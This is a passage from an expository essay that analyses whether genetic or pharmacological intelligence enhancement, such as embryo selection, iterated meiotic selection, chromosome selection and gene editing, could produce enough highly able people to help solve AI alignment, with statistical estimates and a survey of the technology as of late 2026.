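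Readers pointed out that a clone of von Neumann would probably be less able than the original. A person at +6 SD has usually had both exceptional genes and exceptional luck, and a clone inherits only the genes. If genes account for half of the differences between people, the clones would average about +3 SD, a level one person in 740 already reaches. Because the clones would share the same genes, they would vary less than the general population. With a spread of 0.7 SD, only about one of the 100,000 clones would surpass von Neumann. One reader expected about a hundred to surpass him, but assumed that the clones would vary as much as the general population. If genes instead account for 80% of the differences, the clones would average +4.8 SD and several hundred would surpass him.

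Muehlhauser expected people with IQs of 130–170 to build a safe superintelligence in 50 to 150 years, provided that they worked on the right problems and were not racing against anyone building an unsafe one. He thought it was probably false that such people could build an unsafe superintelligence but only a large team with IQs above 200 could build a safe one. If people at 130–170 failed, he thought the cause would probably be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. He cited Stanovich's research and some very clever people he knew who would have considered an AI a success if it merely maximised a mathematical measure of complexity. He called these quick thoughts and noted that colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with some of them.

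One of his readers replied that a pill adding 50 IQ points would not in itself make people more rational, but it would help them learn more from any training in rationality. Another reader thought Muehlhauser had asked the wrong question. A team at IQ 150 might succeed, but this reader thought it mattered more how often such a team would be right when it *believed* it had succeeded, and whether a team at 200 would be right more often. Yudkowsky and Soares's standard also concerns how reliably a team can judge its own success.

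The commenter who hoped for 20 or 30 points, replying to Benson-Tilsen, argued that humans are probably still close to the minimum intelligence needed for technology, because our species is only about a quarter of a million years old. On this view, a small rise in average intelligence might help society a lot with problems like alignment. But we can't infer how quickly things improve above the minimum from the fact that we are near it.

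All these estimates treat the required level of intelligence as fixed. In another online exchange, a sceptic asked why people with an IQ of 200 should control a machine at 400 any better than people at 80 could control someone at 200. Defenders of enhancement answered that the researchers would have to give the machine the right motives when they built it, using principles that hold at every level of intelligence, rather than outwit it. If no such principles exist, and people have to understand each new system well enough to supervise it, the required level will rise with every advance in AI, and no biological gain would be enough for long.

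### How often a large gain produces an extreme result

Benson-Tilsen calculates that strong genetic selection could raise children's IQs by about 50 points, or 3.33 SD. That is less than half of his target of 7 SD above average. The rest would have to come from choosing smart parents, or from the natural variation that makes some children much smarter than others raised in the same way.

The bell curve shows how much natural variation could add. Suppose that the curve holds this far from the average, that the enhanced children vary as much as other people do, and that their parents are average. If a method raises the average by *g* SD, the share of children above a target of *T* SD is 1 − Φ(*T* − *g*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* SD. With *g* = 3.33, about 1 in 260 children would exceed +6 SD, which is 2.67 SD above the new average, and about 1 in 8,000 would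 exceed +7 SD, which is 3.67 SD above it.

About 2,100 such births would therefore produce as many people above +6 SD as the world has now. A programme with 100,000 births would produce about 380, including 12 above +7 SD.

Smarter parents improve these odds greatly. The next table assumes that children are, on average, 60% as far from the mean as their parents, and adds the 50 points to that.

| Parents' average IQ | Enhanced children's average IQ | Above +6 SD | Above +7 SD | Births needed for ten above +7 SD |
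|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 125 | 165 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 260 | 2,600 |
| 150 | 180 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 21 | 210 |

A programme that recruited a few hundred exceptionally able couples could thus produce as many people above +7 SD as one that enhanced 80,000 children of average parents. But few of these people might choose to work on alignment. If one in 10,000 did, the illustrative rate for people with IQs above 145, producing one alignment researcher above +7 SD would take about 80 million births to average parents, more than half of the world's births in a year. If the parents' IQs averaged 150, it would take about 210,000 births. Persuading one in ten of the enhanced people to work on alignment would cut both numbers a thousandfold, a larger reduction than any plausible improvement in the biology would bring.

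The figures for the extremes also depend heavily on the assumptions. If the method added 40 points instead of 50, the share of average parents' children above +7 SD would fall from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 136,000. The assumption about spread matters even more. Enhanced children might vary less than other people, because the method would give them many of the same favourable genetic variants. If their spread were 12 points instead of 15, only 1 in 2,300 would exceed +6 SD and 1 in 440,000 would exceed +7 SD. Even if researchers were quite sure of the average result, their estimate of how many people would reach the level Benson-Tilsen wants could be wrong by a factor of 50.

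### Raising everyone slightly or a few people greatly

A small gain for everyone would also produce more people at the top, since it would move the whole curve. The table shows how many extra people would be above each of three levels under two such gains, and under a programme that adds 50 points to a million children of average parents.

| Change | Extra people above +3 SD | Above +6 SD | Above +7 SD |
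|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 5 points | 20 million | 50 | 0.1 |
| Everyone gains 15 points | 175 million | 2,300 | 8 |
| A million children gain 50 points | 630,000 | 3,800 | 120 |

Raising everyone's IQ by 15 points adds about 2,500 times as many points in total as raising a million children's by 50 each. It produces nearly 300 times as many people above +3 SD, but far fewer above +7 SD. The better choice depends on whether the world needs a few people who can have ideas nobody has had before, or a great many as able as today's good scientists.

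The million children would better serve the hope that enhanced people will find a missing idea in alignment theory, while the broad gain would better serve the hope that abundance would weaken the motive for building dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argues that wide access would also help politically, because most people do not want anyone to build dangerous AI and a gain shared by everyone would help them restrain the few who try. He adds that if only a small group had the technology, a minority with bad aims could capture it, or the group's values could drift from everyone else's.

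These figures assume that a broad gain would help the ablest people as much as everyone else, but many real measures would help them less. Benson-Tilsen strongly supports eliminating lead poisoning, but he doesn't expect it to raise humanity's maximum intelligence by much. It would mostly help people whom lead would have harmed, and the world's ablest people have mostly escaped serious harm already. Eliminating it could therefore raise the average by several points without adding many people above +6 SD.

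### Does each added point help more or less than the last?

How much an extreme gain in ability would help depends on how quickly a researcher's output rises with ability. Suppose Muehlhauser's field consists of people at about +3 SD and would need 100 years to solve alignment, and each extra SD multiplies a researcher's speed by a fixed factor. A field of the same size at +7 SD would then need 35 years if the factor is 1.3, 15 years if it is 1.6, and little more than one year if it is 3.

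The first two factors are roughly the differences in papers and citations that Agarwal and Gaule found per SD among Olympiad contestants. They are only a rough guide, because one SD among contestants is not the same as one SD in the general population. On these figures, enhancement would be very useful for saving time, but it would not make an otherwise hopeless problem solvable.

The enhanced group would also be much smaller than the present field. Assuming individual outputs add up, the 12 people above +7 SD from 100,000 births would match 1,100 researchers at +3 SD only if each additional SD multiplied a person's output by about 3.1. The programme's other children would help too, but a plan that depends on its few most able members works only if output rises steeply with ability.

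A large increase in brain size might bring only a small gain in intelligence. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, an essay comparing brains with AI systems, notes that AI models improve according to a power law, so doubling a model's size or its training data does much less than double its performance. If errors fell with the tenth root of size, for example, doubling the size would remove only 7% of them. Roughly similar laws relate brain size to apparent intelligence across species. But people differ a lot in what they achieve, although their brains are much the same size, so size may be a poor guide to what a gain in intelligence within our species would do.

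Dai thought output rises steeply at the very top. He expected 10,000 copies of the world's most able person to achieve much more than the 10,000 most able people. On the bell curve, the ablest person alive is at about +6.3 SD and the 10,000th at about +4.7 SD, a difference of about 24 IQ points. His evidence was that very few people have a list of achievements on Wikipedia nearly as long as von Neumann's. He said he would be happy to gather the top 10,000 people instead if he was wrong about the difference in output. But when a sceptic suggested hiring brilliant people now, Dai answered that the point was to gain an insurmountable lead in brain emulation, and that anything less would just encourage competitors.

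But a few people can achieve far more than everyone else even if output does not rise steeply with ability. *Giftedness and genius crucial differences* applies a model like Shockley's to personal traits, each of which follows a bell curve. In this model, a few people achieve an enormous amount because they happen to be high in every trait. If von Neumann was such a person, his achievements reflect his energy, memory and interests as well as his intelligence. Raising intelligence alone by 10% would then raise achievement by only 10%, and someone low in the other traits would gain little.

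One reader of Benson-Tilsen's survey predicted a much sharper rise from about +6.3 SD, where people might learn to observe and improve their own ways of thinking, then use the improved methods to improve them again. The reader thought that one person at +7 SD might be enough to put humanity on a good path. The reader's main examples were Einstein and Yudkowsky, which the reader admitted was very little data. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people can improve their thinking this way, but saw no reason for a jump at that level. He also wanted many such people, because a single genius can focus on only one thing at a time and might prefer to work on something else.

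A jump is more plausible in the ability to recognise a correct solution, where Yudkowsky and Soares place most of their hope. In the earlier example, reviewers who accepted one in ten bad proposals had to cut that error rate about 90-fold. They would need 6.5 SD more ability if each extra SD halved their error rate, or about 4 SD more if each removed two thirds of their errors. Starting from that error rate, two steps beyond Einstein would be enough only if each step cut errors more than ninefold. Nobody has measured how this kind of error changes with ability, but abler students see their own biases no better than others do, which suggests that the improvement could be small.

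A small gain in intelligence might be worse than none. In his 2011 essay, Dai assumed that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe superintelligence rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls. People of low ability cannot build a superintelligence, while people of very high ability might build a safe one or know not to try. If humanity is still on the rising side, a programme would have to raise people's intelligence past the peak to reduce the risk.

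Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, uses a "reversal test" to argue that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He asks whether making people *less* intelligent would reduce it, answers no, and reasons that the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. On Dai's curve, however, the answer is not obviously no, because somewhat less able people would have taken longer to build powerful AI and might never have managed it. The test therefore does not rule out a dangerous middle range of intelligence.

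### What researchers could measure early

Psychologists could learn a lot about these returns before anyone is enhanced. They could give people problems that somebody has solved but not yet published, and record how long each person takes. If the time fell by a similar proportion with each SD of ability, that would suggest steady returns. If only the most able people solved some of the problems, no matter how long the others worked, that would suggest a threshold. Teams of less able people should attempt the same problems, since a threshold for individuals matters less if people below it can solve the problems together.

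Such a study would need to include enough people from the very top. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, argue that studies of experts often find no link between ability and skill because their samples lack such people. If ability follows a bell curve, about 260,000 living people are above +4 SD and about 2,400 are above +5 SD. That is enough to study, but most adult IQ tests stop at or near +4 SD. Researchers would need harder tests, much as SMPY used a university entrance exam to test 13-year-olds. They could also ask participants how confident they were in each answer, to see whether false confidence falls as ability rises.

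The first enhanced children could show how large the gain was. Comparing them with their unenhanced siblings would remove most of the effect of family background. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about 15 points. At that spread, 100 pairs would be enough to measure the average gain to within about three points. Finding out whether enhanced children varied less in IQ than other people would take a larger group.

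Those results could be available by the time the children were about 13, but nobody would yet know what the children could discover. SMPY could not compare its participants' patents and academic posts until another 20 years had passed. A programme that waited for similar evidence before choosing its target would spend more than 30 years on its first generation alone.

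## Could genetic methods produce a large enough gain?

Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people with IQs about 105 points above average. The only genetic method on sale in late 2026, embryo selection, adds about seven points in good conditions. In embryo selection, parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have a company score their embryos' genomes, then choose which embryo to implant. Supporters of enhancement are counting on stronger methods that would assemble an unusually favourable genome in the laboratory. Nobody has yet made any of these work in humans, and all of them depend on predicting intelligence from DNA.

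### How DNA predicts IQ

People's genomes differ at millions of places, usually by a single DNA letter. Researchers take hundreds of thousands of people who have sat a cognitive test and check, at each place, whether people with one version score slightly higher than people with the other. Almost every difference they find is tiny, often a small fraction of an IQ point. A polygenic score adds these differences up:

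score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and *b* is the variant's estimated effect. The newest commercial model uses about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

Geneticists judge a genetic score for IQ by how much of the variation in people's IQ it predicts. Benson-Tilsen relies on a public score that predicts a little over 12%. The screening company Herasight reports 16.4% for its own score among unrelated people of European ancestry, but it doesn't disclose exactly how the score is built.

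Such figures can overstate what parents would gain. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* notes that genetically similar people also tend to live in similar places and in similar social and economic circumstances. A score can therefore include effects of those circumstances that look like effects of DNA. Comparing siblings mostly avoids this problem, because siblings share a home and each inherits a random mix of their parents' variants.

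A UC Davis magazine article reports that the latest genetic score for years of education predicts about 15% of the differences among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings. Scores for cognitive ability seem to lose less accuracy among siblings. Herasight's score predicts about 12.6% of the differences in test results between siblings, compared with 16.4% among unrelated people.

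### The best of ten embryos

The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo is

gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*

*E*(*n*) is how many SDs the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average. For ten draws it is 1.54. The other term, *s*, is the SD of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. About half of genetic variation occurs within families, so *s* = 15 × √(*R*²/2), where *R*² is the share of sibling differences that the score predicts.

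In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, released a model that it says predicts about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. That gives a spread of 4.6 points (15 × √0.095). Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 7 points (1.54 × 4.6).

Nucleus's founder advertised 14 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) says this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and that the company's technical paper puts the benefit over an average embryo at half that. The geneticist Sasha Gusev had already criticised such comparisons in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* (2024). Parents who decline the test will rarely get the lowest-scoring embryo, because theirs is chosen without regard to score.

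Published estimates of the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos range from 3 IQ points to more than 11. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave the highest in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), and Ehud Karavani and colleagues gave the lowest in a 2019 paper in *Cell*. Gwern extended Shulman and Bostrom's work in *Embryo selection* and calculated an upper limit of about 9 points. The estimates all use much the same formula, so almost all of the disagreement comes from how well the genetic score is assumed to predict IQ.

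| Estimate | Share of sibling differences predicted | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues (2019) | 3–4% (implied) | about 3 points |
| Gusev, score available in 2024 | 4.9% | 3.5 points |
| Gusev, best possible score | 14% | 6 points |
| Nucleus (2026) | 19% | 7 points |
| Gwern, best possible score | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom (2014) | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |

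Nucleus's 19% is compatible with Gusev's ceiling of 14%, because Gusev's figure is a share of the differences in test scores, while Nucleus's is a share of the differences in underlying ability, after an adjustment for errors in the test. The test has only 13 questions, and when people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.6. Without the adjustment, Nucleus's figure falls to 11–12%, which is below Gusev's ceiling. Applying the same adjustment to the ceiling would raise it to about 23%, and the best of ten embryos would then gain about 8 points.

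The adjustment is reasonable, since parents care more about a child's ability than about one test result. But it assumes that a few minutes of verbal and numerical puzzles are a fair sample of intelligence. Better genetic scores may also be possible, because the 14% ceiling covers mainly common variants. Whole-genome studies suggest that common and rare variants together account for perhaps 33–40% of the differences in cognitive ability. Even a genetic score that captured the full 40% would add only about 10 points.

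Assuming ten usable embryos is also optimistic. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* describes a Californian couple who needed three rounds of IVF to get eight embryos with the right number of chromosomes. With five embryos, Nucleus's gain falls to about 5 points. The gain is also smaller for families of non-European ancestry, because researchers developed the scores mainly on Europeans. Herasight's score had 66% of its usual effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian sample was small. At those rates, a 7-point gain would shrink to 4 or 5 points.

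These are averages, and a single family could easily see no benefit. By Nucleus's figures, a child from the top-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than a child from a randomly chosen one about 69% of the time. Karavani's team looked at 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them, even though height is much easier to predict than IQ.

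Making more embryos helps less and less as the number grows. With Nucleus's score, choosing the best of 100 embryos would gain 12 points, the best of 1,000 15 points, and the best of a million about 22. One round of selection, however large, cannot produce the people Benson-Tilsen wants.

### Repeated selection

Breeders change animals far more than this by selecting again in every generation. Humans take decades to grow up, but laboratories might be able to avoid that wait with in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm from other cells. If it worked in humans, technicians could turn cells from the best embryo in one batch into eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from another selected embryo, and choose again. Each round might take months.

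If every round added 7 points, seven rounds would add about 50. Shulman and Bostrom, who assumed a more optimistic score, estimated a maximum gain of 65 points from five rounds and 130 from ten, before allowing for diminishing returns.

The returns diminish because a couple has only four copies of each chromosome between them, so selection within one family soon uses up the useful variation. A programme could continue by bringing in an unrelated line at each round, but after seven rounds a child could have 128 genetic founders who each contributed less than 1% of its DNA. Many parents who would be willing to choose among their own embryos might not want such a child.

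Benson-Tilsen prefers a version without embryos, which he calls iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number to make an egg or sperm. Technicians would put cells through meiosis in a dish, read the resulting genomes, fuse the best cells and repeat. He estimates this could provide more than 10 SD of selection on the score for very roughly $100,000 and a few months of work, once somebody can induce meiosis in cells that keep growing.

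### Choosing chromosomes and editing genes

Chromosome selection would be less random. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and one copy in each pair usually has a better score than the other. Technicians would take the better copy of every pair from each parent and combine them in one cell.

The expected gain can be calculated from the bell curve. If variants are spread along the chromosomes in proportion to length, choosing the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome raises the score by about 3.7 SD. With a predictor as accurate as Nucleus's, that is 24 IQ points, more than choosing the best of a million embryos would give. With ten unrelated people instead of two parents, there are 20 copies of each chromosome to choose from, and a cell with the best two of each would score about 10.6 SD above average.

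Gene editing would write favourable variants directly into a cell, including ones that neither parent carries. Supporters roughly estimate that a gain of 15 IQ points would take about 75 edits if scientists knew exactly which variants to change. At that rate, a gain of 50 points would take about 250.

Editing even one site safely is difficult. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and in 2020 a team led by the geneticist Dieter Egli found that in human embryos this could destroy a whole chromosome. In June 2026 the same team announced that it had edited early human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, and had detected no chromosome damage (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*). The team still called clinical use premature.

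Small risks add up over hundreds of edits. If, for illustration, each edit had a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious damage, 250 edits would seriously damage about 22% of embryos. Technicians could reduce the danger by editing stem cells, growing many copies and keeping only those without errors. But they would then have to turn a stem cell into a baby, which nobody knows how to do safely. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that making many edits at once may be "quite a few years away". Until then, he expects embryo selection to have most of the practical effect, and he calls laboratory-made eggs a priority because they would give parents many more embryos to choose from.

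### The 50-point calculation

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of a 50-point gain, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, takes three lines.

1. A score that predicts more than 12% of the differences in IQ has a correlation with IQ of at least √(1/9), or 1/3.
2. Strong methods could produce a genome 10 SD above average on that score.
3. The expected gain is 10 × 1/3 = 3.3 SD, or 50 IQ points.

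The 12% in the first line describes people in general, but the calculation needs only the part that DNA itself causes. This was a serious weakness when Benson-Tilsen published the calculation in 2024. Using the 4.9% that Gusev gave for siblings at that time reduces the gain to 33 points. If the companies' figures are right, newer scores have more than made up the difference. The table also shows the gain from chromosome selection with a single couple.

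| Share of sibling differences predicted | Correlation with IQ | Gain from 10 SD | Gain from one couple's best chromosomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 0.22 | 33 points | 12 points |
| 12% | 0.35 | 52 points | 19 points |
| 19% | 0.44 | 65 points | 24 points |

A genome 10 SD above average, as in the second line, would not have to contain anything strange. Nobody could find one by searching, because on a bell curve only about one person in 10²³ would be that far above average. Suppose 10,000 variants matter equally, and each has two equally common versions. An average person then carries 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000. The SD is about 71 copies, so a person at +10 SD would carry about 10,700, or 53.5% instead of 50%.

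It is harder to say whether one couple could supply such a genome. Choosing the better copy of each whole chromosome from each parent would give only 3.7 SD. To reach 10 SD, technicians would have to divide each parent's genome into about 157 pieces, or about seven per chromosome, and choose the better version of every piece. A natural egg or sperm usually has only one or two breaks in each chromosome, so reaching 10 SD with only the couple's own DNA is arithmetically possible but would take several rounds of meiosis in a dish.

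The third line is the least certain because it assumes that each extra SD on the score adds as much at +9 as at +1. A study of half a million people contains almost nobody beyond +4.5 SD, so there are no data to test this directly. If each SD above +4 added only half as much, the 50-point gain would fall to 35.

Even a gain of the full 50 points would leave most children far short of Benson-Tilsen's target. A gain of 65 points would help, but that estimate relies on the newest commercial score and on extending a straight line far beyond the data.

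### The state of the cell

A cell can have an excellent genome and still be unable to grow into a healthy baby, because it also needs the right epigenetic state. This is the pattern of chemical marks, on DNA and on the proteins it winds around, that controls which genes are active. Skin cells and brain cells have the same genes, but different ones are active in each. A fertilised egg needs a state that lets it produce every kind of cell.

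Some of the marks also depend on which parent a gene came from. For roughly 100 human genes, only the mother's copy or only the father's copy is normally active. The body sets these marks while it makes eggs and sperm. In 1984 biologists made mouse embryos with two sets of chromosomes from mothers or two from fathers. The embryos had a full set of DNA but died before birth.

A cell that has spent months in a dish being selected or edited would probably have the wrong epigenetic marks. Cloning runs into the same problem. Dolly the sheep, cloned from an adult udder cell, was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and cloned animals often die early or grow abnormally. Benson-Tilsen calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck. He divides it into two open problems: learning which epigenetic states lead to healthy development, and putting a chosen cell into one of them.

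Chromosome selection might get around this problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already carry the right marks. But reading a sperm's DNA normally destroys the sperm, so technicians would need an indirect way to tell which chromosomes it held. They would then have to move single chromosomes between cells without damaging them. Editing a natural embryo would also preserve most of the marks, but an early embryo has only a few cells, which makes it hard to attempt hundreds of edits and check the results.

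Scientists could test much of this in mice and monkeys. But an error that slightly disturbed human brain development might not be obvious in an animal, or even in a baby. That kind of error would matter more than usual in a programme meant to produce exceptional thinkers.

### Would the prediction hold so far out?

Most variants in a polygenic score probably do nothing themselves, but people usually inherit them with a nearby variant that affects the brain. This matters little when parents choose among their own embryos, because siblings inherit long stretches of DNA intact.

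Not knowing which variant has the effect should not matter much for repeated selection either. Two variants 50,000 letters apart separate in only about one in 2,000 eggs or sperm, so about 99.5% of such pairs would stay together through ten rounds. It matters more for editing, because changing a marker achieves nothing if the variant with the effect is a neighbour left unchanged. If scientists had three equally likely candidates for each useful variant, they would have to edit all three and accept three times the risk. Larger studies with more varied populations would narrow down the candidates.

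A bigger uncertainty is whether the effects keep adding up beyond the normal range. They seem to add up within it, because simple sums predict about as well as more complicated models. But hundreds of changes that each help an average brain might interfere with one another when combined. Beren, who wrote the essay that compares enhanced people to a successor species, also worries that stronger selection on an imperfect score increasingly favours the score's errors over the trait itself.

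Supporters can point to selective breeding, where the effects of many small genetic variants can keep adding up well beyond the starting range. Researchers raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 line side by side on the same feed. At eight weeks the older type weighed 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg, far outside the range of the original birds. In an Illinois experiment, plant breeders raised the oil content of maize from about 5% to about 20% over a century.

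Gusev replies that breeders choose parents from much larger populations and can control the environment in which the animals grow up. For repeated selection, a more important difference seems to be that chicken breeders weigh every generation before choosing the next, so they find out when a prediction has stopped working. A laboratory that ran seven rounds in a dish would lose this feedback, which made ordinary breeding reliable, because no child would grow up until after the last round. A cautious programme might stop at 20 or 30 points and see how those children developed before going further, but this would take decades.

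### Harm to other traits

The chickens also developed leg and heart problems. Selecting for intelligence could also have harmful side effects, because many of the variants that affect intelligence affect other traits too. Gusev reports that the genetic influences on IQ correlate at 0.21 with those on autism and at −0.25 with those on conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and hard-working. In Gusev's simulation, picking the best of ten embryos for education raised the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4.

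Small side effects would grow with stronger selection. Suppose 2% of children are autistic, common variants account for 12% of the differences in susceptibility, and the score captures 62% of the common genetic influence on ability, as Nucleus says its own score does. Ten SD of selection would then raise the share of autistic children to about 7%. If common variants account for 10% of the differences in conscientiousness, average conscientiousness would fall by about 0.6 SD. That could matter for researchers who need patience and care, though it is small compared with a gain of 50 or 60 IQ points.

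More reassuringly, when Herasight checked its score against 20 psychological traits in American children, higher scores were linked to fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and were not linked to more autistic traits. Benson-Tilsen also expects that technicians could select for health and sanity at the same time as intelligence. This might reduce the gain in intelligence only slightly. Given an accurate score for a trait whose genetic correlation with intelligence is −0.25, holding that trait constant would reduce the gain by about 3%.

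That solution works only for traits that researchers have measured well. Scores for personality are poor, and there are none for wisdom or intellectual honesty. A programme could protect children against well-studied illnesses and still change their characters in ways nobody had thought to check.

### Why has evolution not done it already?

If a few hundred changes to the genome would make people much smarter, and being smart helps people survive, natural selection should have made the changes long ago. Writers on enhancement call this argument Algernon's law, after the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story that becomes brilliant for a short time after an operation. As Benson-Tilsen states it, any change to the brain that evolution could have made but did not must have been neutral or harmful to reproduction.

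The argument is strongest against simple improvements, such as a pill that raises the level of one brain chemical, and weaker against selection on thousands of variants. Each child is born with about 70 new mutations, and natural selection removes slightly harmful ones so slowly that everyone carries many of them. Benson-Tilsen's first answer is that a programme could remove far more of these mutations than evolution could, because it could select much more strongly.

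He also points out that the traits people want now differ from those evolution favored. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but it would do little harm in a society with plenty of food. A larger head made childbirth riskier before surgeons could deliver babies by caesarean section. And a variant that made people a little cleverer but led them to have fewer children would have disappeared, although many parents might want it.

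These answers explain why some improvements could remain, but not how many would be free of serious costs. The one-in-10,000 children in the SMPY and Duke studies mostly grew up to do well, which is some evidence that high intelligence is not generally ruinous, at least up to about +4 SD. There is nobody at +7 SD to study, and a trade-off could appear there that is not visible at +4 SD.

### Where the technology stood in late 2026

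In the United States, anyone with enough money can already have embryos ranked by predicted intelligence. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Nucleus offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits including height, eye colour and intelligence. Herasight and other companies also score embryos. No federal law prevents parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence.

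The companies have attracted official criticism, but nobody has stopped them. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the American advertising industry's watchdog found Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for American fertility doctors, concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening on patients, but its advice is not legally binding.

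In Britain, the fertility regulator allows clinics to test embryos only for serious genetic conditions. Some patients have got round this by asking for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company.

Embryo editing is much further from use. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and spent three years in prison. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American companies, Origin Genomics and Preventive, that hope to prevent inherited diseases by editing embryos. Origin was testing its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos and on other cells in dishes. American law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any experiment that would lead to an edited baby, and TecnoAndroid reports that dozens of countries ban edited pregnancies.

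Origin's founder, Cathy Tie, rules out editing for traits such as intelligence and wants Congress to lift the ban so that editing can be used to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that such companies are not being honest and that their real business is improving babies. Whichever of them is right, the case for legalising the technology now includes a public promise not to enhance anyone. That promise may help researchers develop safer editing tools, but it will make it harder for a programme like Benson-Tilsen's to use them openly.

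Laboratory-made eggs and sperm would help the most, because repeated selection depends on them. Biologists have produced healthy mice from such cells, but the human versions are incomplete. In August 2026, Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* reported that a University of Pennsylvania team had turned human skin or blood cells into early-stage sperm cells. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, the team combined the human cells with supporting cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the result into live mice. Some of the cells began meiosis, the cell division that leads to sperm, but none matured fully.

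Eggs have been just as difficult. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got 82 of the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes. The eggs discarded chromosomes more or less at random, so the resulting embryos had the wrong ones. The entrepreneur Varsavsky writes in *La beca que lleva el nombre de mi padre* that the company Gameto grew out of a 2020 donation for research on making human eggs from stem cells, but that the research never produced one. In October 2026 the drug company Ferring agreed to buy Gameto for up to $1.38 billion to get a different product, a laboratory-made version of the ovarian tissue that surrounds an egg.

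Some companies are nevertheless trying to sell laboratory sperm production before the evidence supports it. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) examines claims that laboratories can already make human sperm, and calls the attempts to sell the technology premature. Beren estimates that the full set of methods, including artificial wombs for very large programmes, is 15 to 30 years from wide use. British law bars clinics from using laboratory-made eggs or sperm in treatment, so Parliament would have to change it before patients there could have children this way.

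## Could adults be enhanced instead, and would any method come in time?

Even if a clinic could produce a highly enhanced embryo tomorrow, the child would not start work on alignment until the late 2040s. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026), which answers people who think AI will arrive too soon for genetic methods to matter, puts the delay at 15 to 20 years. When a critic suggested 20 to 25, he replied that von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. Very few people do that, though the programme would aim to produce more people who can. He also says that just understanding the alignment problem takes years, so 20 years seems a fair middle figure.

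Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody has a method that adds anything close to 3 SD to an adult. If one existed, a programme could use it on people who already work on alignment and have shown good judgement. A researcher at +4 SD would then reach +7 SD, which is Benson-Tilsen's target. An embryo programme that added 50 points to the children of average parents would get only about one child in 8,000 that far. Adults can also consent, unlike embryos.

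### Drugs and gene editing

The only enhancers in wide use among adults are stimulants, which mostly work by raising the levels of brain chemicals that help control attention and effort. In Carl Roberts and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis of trials in healthy adults, modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance on mental tests by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine made no reliable difference. On the IQ scale these gains would be two or three points, and they last only while the drug is active.

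The results look worse on a complex problem. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people the same three drugs and a placebo on different days, and asked them to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and made more moves, but chose them less well. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. If the same is true of research, stimulants would do the least for the best researchers, who are the people a programme would most want to enhance.

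Benson-Tilsen dismisses stimulants, brain training and most kinds of brain stimulation as far too weak. He thinks magnetic stimulation, for example, might remove something that holds a person back, but would probably not make them perform better than they already do on days when nothing holds them back.

Benson-Tilsen is more curious about signalling molecules. A few hormones and similar chemicals switch on whole networks of genes, and one of them might return an adult brain to the state in which children learn so easily. In a small trial in 2013, Judit Gervain and colleagues trained young men to name musical pitches, which adults almost never learn to do. The men did somewhat better on valproate, an epilepsy drug that seems to reopen such a learning period in rodents, than on a placebo. But a growing brain cuts away many of its long-distance connections, and a drug may not restore them.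 Benson-Tilsen says he has not looked into this method enough to know whether it makes sense.

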